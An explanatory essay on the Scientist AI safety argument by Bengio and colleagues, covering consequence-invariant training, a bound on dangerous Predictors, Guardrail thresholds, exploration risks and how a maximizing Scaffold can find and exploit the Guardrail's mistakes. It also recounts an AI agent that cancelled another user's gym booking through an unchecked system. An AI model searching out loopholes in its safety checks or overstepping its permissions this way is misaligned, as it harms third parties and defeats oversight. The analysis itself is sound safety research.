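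One example shows what the condition rules out. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the probability of moving up is whatever the Predictor announces, as long as the announcement is between 25% and 75%. A Predictor with a hidden preference for the number 5 could announce 75% whenever the number was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above. But swapping up and down is a permitted shuffle, so an invariant Predictor that pushes the number up at −3 must push it down equally hard at 3. It therefore can't steer towards 5 from both −3 and 3. It could still steer towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged, and Bengio and colleagues point out this gap themselves.

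### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Real training never quite reaches the exact posterior, so Bengio and colleagues also need to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its Guardrail raises the log-odds of that event by more than a fixed limit, compared with a system that never answers. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).

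Now group all possible Predictors into bands with roughly the same training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

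The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the strength of the result depends on the case for C and R being small, and nobody can compute either directly. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical messages each, which can happen only if the Guardrail misjudges all 10,000 messages. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them would make every mistake.

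That number depends almost entirely on the assumption that the Predictor's errors are independent. A Predictor that had failed to learn how slow manipulation works might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and this could easily be far more common than it would be if the errors were independent. Bengio and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and they would count such a Predictor as dangerous. But they have not yet shown for any specific harm that such Predictors are rare.

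The full argument also has other conditions:

- Nobody has designed the prior or the dataset to bring about particular effects.
- The exact posterior would be safe behind the Guardrail over the whole period of use.
- The network starts from random weights. Bengio said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, that fine-tuning an existing model would lose the guarantees.

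The definition of "dangerous" also uses probabilities from the posterior, not from the real world. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a Predictor that misses it doesn't count as dangerous.

### Where the agency goes

According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement about the paper, the argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. The last exclusion also appears in the paper's abstract, where the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system".

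In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that a competitive AI has to run experiments, use tools and adapt. They argue that the system as a whole can do all this, as long as people or audited code in the Scaffold take the actions. The Predictor may receive a tool's results as part of a question, but its training must not reward it for steering the world through the tools. The safety argument would not cover a Predictor trained on the results of its own actions.

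Thompson sampling in the clinic fits this division of labour well. The Predictor only answers the question about the drugs, and an exact posterior probability is consequence-invariant. The Scaffold does everything else. The loop has near-optimal regret without violating consequence-invariant training.

In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) illustrated an earlier version of the rarity argument with the game of Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a player has to find a hundred good moves, random play succeeds with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. He argued that Predictors with hidden goals of similar difficulty are just as unlikely to arise by chance. But a Scaffold can play the whole game well without relying on chance, if each turn it queries an accurate Predictor for how likely each of the hundred moves is to win and plays the best one. Over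 a hundred turns, this takes 10,000 queries.

Bengio and colleagues compare bringing about a difficult harmful outcome to finding a needle in a haystack, which nobody can do reliably without a signal of how close they are. Their design withholds that signal from training, but anyone who asks an accurate Predictor about the outcome can still get that signal from its answers.

A Scaffold can steer even by releasing only accurate forecasts. In the example of the moving number, any announcement between 25% and 75% becomes correct once the Scaffold makes it, so accuracy alone does not determine which one it makes. If it announces 75% when the number is below 5 and 25% otherwise, the number will be within two steps of 5 about 93% of the time in the long run. Bengio and colleagues anticipate this problem and require the Scaffold to choose between such forecasts by explicit, audited criteria, such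 as the lowest predicted harm.

### Auditing the goal

Their general reply is that any goal is then explicit in the Scaffold, where people can inspect it, instead of hidden in the network's weights. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described building an agent by asking the Predictor how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. He agreed with the interviewer that the idea was to choose actions that raise this probability while keeping some of the Predictor's safety properties. LawZero's plan therefore includes a maximization step. An auditor could find that step, read the goal and change it, which is an advantage over a network that has learned its goal from rewards.

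The advantage is smaller when the maximizing is built into the question. The clinic's program has no code that compares the drugs, and a system doesn't need such code to answer a request for a likely account of how somebody achieved a goal. An auditor who read only the clinic's code would find a random-number generator and might conclude that the system doesn't optimize.

The audit therefore has to include the questions. Scientist AI is easier to audit in this respect than the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, whose goal is in its training labels, because people ask the Predictor questions in ordinary language. But millions of questions are much harder to audit, especially if another AI wrote them.

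The design also lets the Scaffold take proposals from an untrusted agentic model and use the Predictor only as a Guardrail. The goal behind the proposals may then be in that model's weights, where an audit of the Scaffold won't reveal it.

Even an explicit and harmless goal can lead to harm that an audit of the goal would miss. *AI Safety* recounts how an Australian asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It removed the person at the front of the queue and then couldn't restore the booking.

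### Acting on one theory or on all of them

The danger of a bad action also depends on how the Scaffold uses the posterior. Suppose an action is the best one under a theory with a posterior probability of 1%, but ruinous under every other theory. Thompson sampling takes the action whenever it draws that theory. If the posterior stays the same, the probability of this happening at least once in 100 rounds is

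1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The posterior may well stay the same, because the safe actions may provide no evidence about the theory. The program would then have to cause the ruin to learn that the theory is false.

A Scaffold that averages over all the theories takes the ruin into account. If the risky action earns 2 under the improbable theory and loses 1,000 under the others, its average is about −990. The Scaffold therefore never takes it when a safe action earns 1.

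Averaging protects against ruin only if the rewards have suitable values. If the action earned 1,000,000 under the improbable theory, its average reward would be about 9,000, and the Scaffold would take it at once. Thompson sampling would at least wait until it drew that theory. Averaging also fails if the reward function doesn't score ruin lower than an ordinary failure. For example, if a clinic's reward function gives 1 point for a cure and 0 for everything else, a patient who dies scores the same as one who survives uncured.

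### Irreversible harm

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved a more general and more alarming result. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its performance approaches the best possible from its current situation. This is a weak standard, because an agent in an inescapable trap meets it once it performs as well as the trap allows.

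They considered agents that meet this standard in every computable environment. For the strongest version of the standard, they proved that any event, including the agent's own destruction or any other disaster, either happens eventually or goes permanently out of the agent's reach. Thompson sampling meets a weaker version, which requires good performance only on average over time, and there any such event either happens or stops being regularly within reach.

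The reason is that such an agent has to keep trying everything. Even if it has tried something a thousand times without benefit, there is still a possible environment that matches everything observed so far, but in which the next attempt brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that never makes that attempt would do badly in that environment, so it can't be optimal in all of them. But if an agent keeps trying something that has at least some fixed chance of causing a disaster each time, a disaster is eventually certain.

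An agent that averages over theories can stop exploring. In one of their examples, a safe action always earns 0.5. A second action earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 after that, with a 50% chance that it never starts to work. The averaging agent has good reason to try the second action early on. But if the action fails at step 100, the probability that it will ever work is only about 1%. Trying again is then worth at most 0.455, less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent gives up. Thompson sampling would eventually draw a theory in which the second action has started to work, and try it again.

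Leike and colleagues treated this unwillingness to explore as a weakness of averaging agents, but Cohen and colleagues think it looks reasonable when exploration can be fatal.

Their theorem doesn't give a time by which the disaster will happen. It doesn't apply to a clinic with only two hypotheses, but it does apply to the agent that Leike and colleagues studied, which draws from a posterior over all computable environments. If someone used a Scientist AI's theories in the same way, the exploration that makes the system perform well in the long run would also make it dangerous.

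Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. The agent maximizes its average expected reward, but sometimes defers to the mentor and lets it choose the action. It defers more often when it expects to learn more. As it learns, the probability of deferring falls to zero, and in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. The mentor has to be trustworthy, since the agent's exploration is no safer than the mentor's choices.

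### The Guardrail's threshold

Scientist AI's protection is the Guardrail, which checks each output before the Scaffold releases it:

1. The Scaffold asks the Predictor a question and gets a probability, q.
2. It asks how likely the harmful event is if it releases q.
3. It asks how likely the same event is if it releases nothing.
4. It withholds q if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold α or more.

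In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this answer will lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7, and a guardrail with any sensible threshold would block the answer.

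This rule works only if doing nothing is safe, but a patient who gets no drug may die. A guardrail for actions therefore needs a cautious default, such as the standard drug.

The Guardrail takes consequences into account by design, but this doesn't conflict with consequence-invariant training, because its rule is part of the Scaffold. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio called the Guardrail "a kind of agentic thing" whose only goal is to avoid dangerous actions.

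A Guardrail would make Thompson sampling much safer in the example with the 1% theory. The Predictor averages over theories, so it would forecast a 99% chance of ruin, and the Guardrail would block the action whenever the program drew the 1% theory.

But the rule applies to one release at a time. With a threshold of 0.1, a hundred releases could each raise the log-odds by 0.09 and still pass. If these increases added up, the odds of harm would grow by a factor of about 8,000, from one in a million to almost 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a risk budget for the whole series of releases, but leave the details to future work. The problem is important for Thompson sampling because a single task may take hundreds of rounds.

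### Caution about improbable theories

Averaging over theories can also hide a danger. If an action is harmless under theories with a total probability of 99% and ruinous under one theory with a probability of 1%, the average chance of ruin is only 1%. A guardrail that blocks actions when this average exceeds 5% would allow it.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter rule. It compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows who. A majority vote fails if that person is in the minority, so the safe course is to listen to whichever plausible member predicts the most harm.

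To decide which theories are plausible, they rank them by posterior probability. A theory qualifies if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. (This α is different from the Guardrail threshold above.) If the posterior probabilities are 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, the first three theories qualify when α is 0.05, and all four qualify when α is 0.005.

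The safety argument includes a proof that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the plausible set. The highest harm estimate in that set is then never below the true probability of harm for any action. A simpler version applies when the data are independent draws from an unchanging source. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm doesn't underestimate the harm, but the proof doesn't show how much data is enough.

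The table compares the methods on the two examples, with a limit of 5% on the chance of ruin and an α small enough to include the 1% theory.

| Method | Ruinous under 99% of the posterior | Ruinous under 1% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling without a Guardrail | Takes the action in 1% of rounds | Takes the action in 99% of rounds |
| Guardrail using the average | Blocks it | Allows it |
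| Guardrail using the most cautious plausible theory | Blocks it | Blocks it |

The stricter rule can be far too cautious. Suppose the true theory takes only 20 bits to describe, so its prior probability is about one in a million. For 95% confidence, the Guardrail would have to consider theories with posterior probabilities down to about one in 20 million. A realistic theory of the world would need many more bits, and some improbable theory would probably predict disaster for almost any action.

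In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high, ending the episode. An agent that pursues high rewards therefore also risks an explosion. Each episode lasted up to 25 rounds, and they ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

With a small α, the cautious Guardrail rejected nearly every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With an α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a Guardrail that used the true theory failed often when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

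### Searching for the Guardrail's mistakes

With a large α, the cautious Guardrail also usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, where mistakes mattered most. It overestimated harm often enough overall, but mostly for less dangerous actions.

Such mistakes are much more serious if the Scaffold maximizes. In the earlier example of a hard goal, 98% of the sampled plans were extreme. Suppose the Guardrail blocks 999 of every 1,000 extreme plans and none of the others. If the Scaffold samples plans until one passes, the plan that passes is extreme only about 5% of the time.

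Now suppose the Scaffold considers 10,000 different extreme plans and picks the plan most likely to succeed from all those that pass. If the Guardrail's mistakes are independent, about ten extreme plans will pass, and the chance that none does is less than one in 20,000. Extreme plans succeed 500 times as often as unusual ones in this example, so the Scaffold will almost certainly choose an extreme plan, even if nobody intends it to.

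Thompson sampling would have the same problem, because it also searches for the best action. If the Scaffold restricts it to actions that pass the Guardrail, it will often find the ones that pass by mistake.

With exact posteriors and a small enough α, the cautious rule would withstand this search because its guarantee covers every action at once, including those a Scaffold has chosen for their low harm estimates. But a neural network only approximates the posterior. The 2024 paper therefore lists as an open problem how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

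The 2026 bound doesn't solve this problem. It assumes that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes, which a Predictor is unlikely to make by accident. But a maximizing Scaffold can find whatever mistakes exist and coordinate them itself. If deployment included such a Scaffold, most imperfect Predictors might count as dangerous, and R could be so close to 1 that the inequality would be true but useless.

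Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial questions from the scope of their argument. They also say that a definition of harm good enough to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

In his 2025 talk, Bengio said that researchers would also have to design agents that don't exploit the Guardrail. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he called the completely adversarial case "hopeless" because no guardrail is perfect. He proposes having the same network choose the actions and estimate the harm, and training it not to optimize too hard where its harm estimates are uncertain. The network would also estimate how reliable its answers are, and the system would reject actions when the estimated reliability is low.

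This should help with mistakes that the network makes with low confidence, but a search would still find those made with high confidence. Joint training also has no effect on a search run after training, in ordinary code that queries the Predictor about one action after another.

Limiting the number of candidates may be more effective for that kind of search. If the Scaffold could consider only ten extreme plans instead of 10,000, the chance that at least one would pass the Guardrail by mistake would be about 1%. Adding a second check with the same error rate would also bring the chance to about 1%, even with all 10,000 plans, provided that its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Querying the same Predictor twice would add little, because it would probably make the same mistake both times. The architecture in *AI Safety* includes independent verifiers, ordinary software controls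 and separate monitoring.
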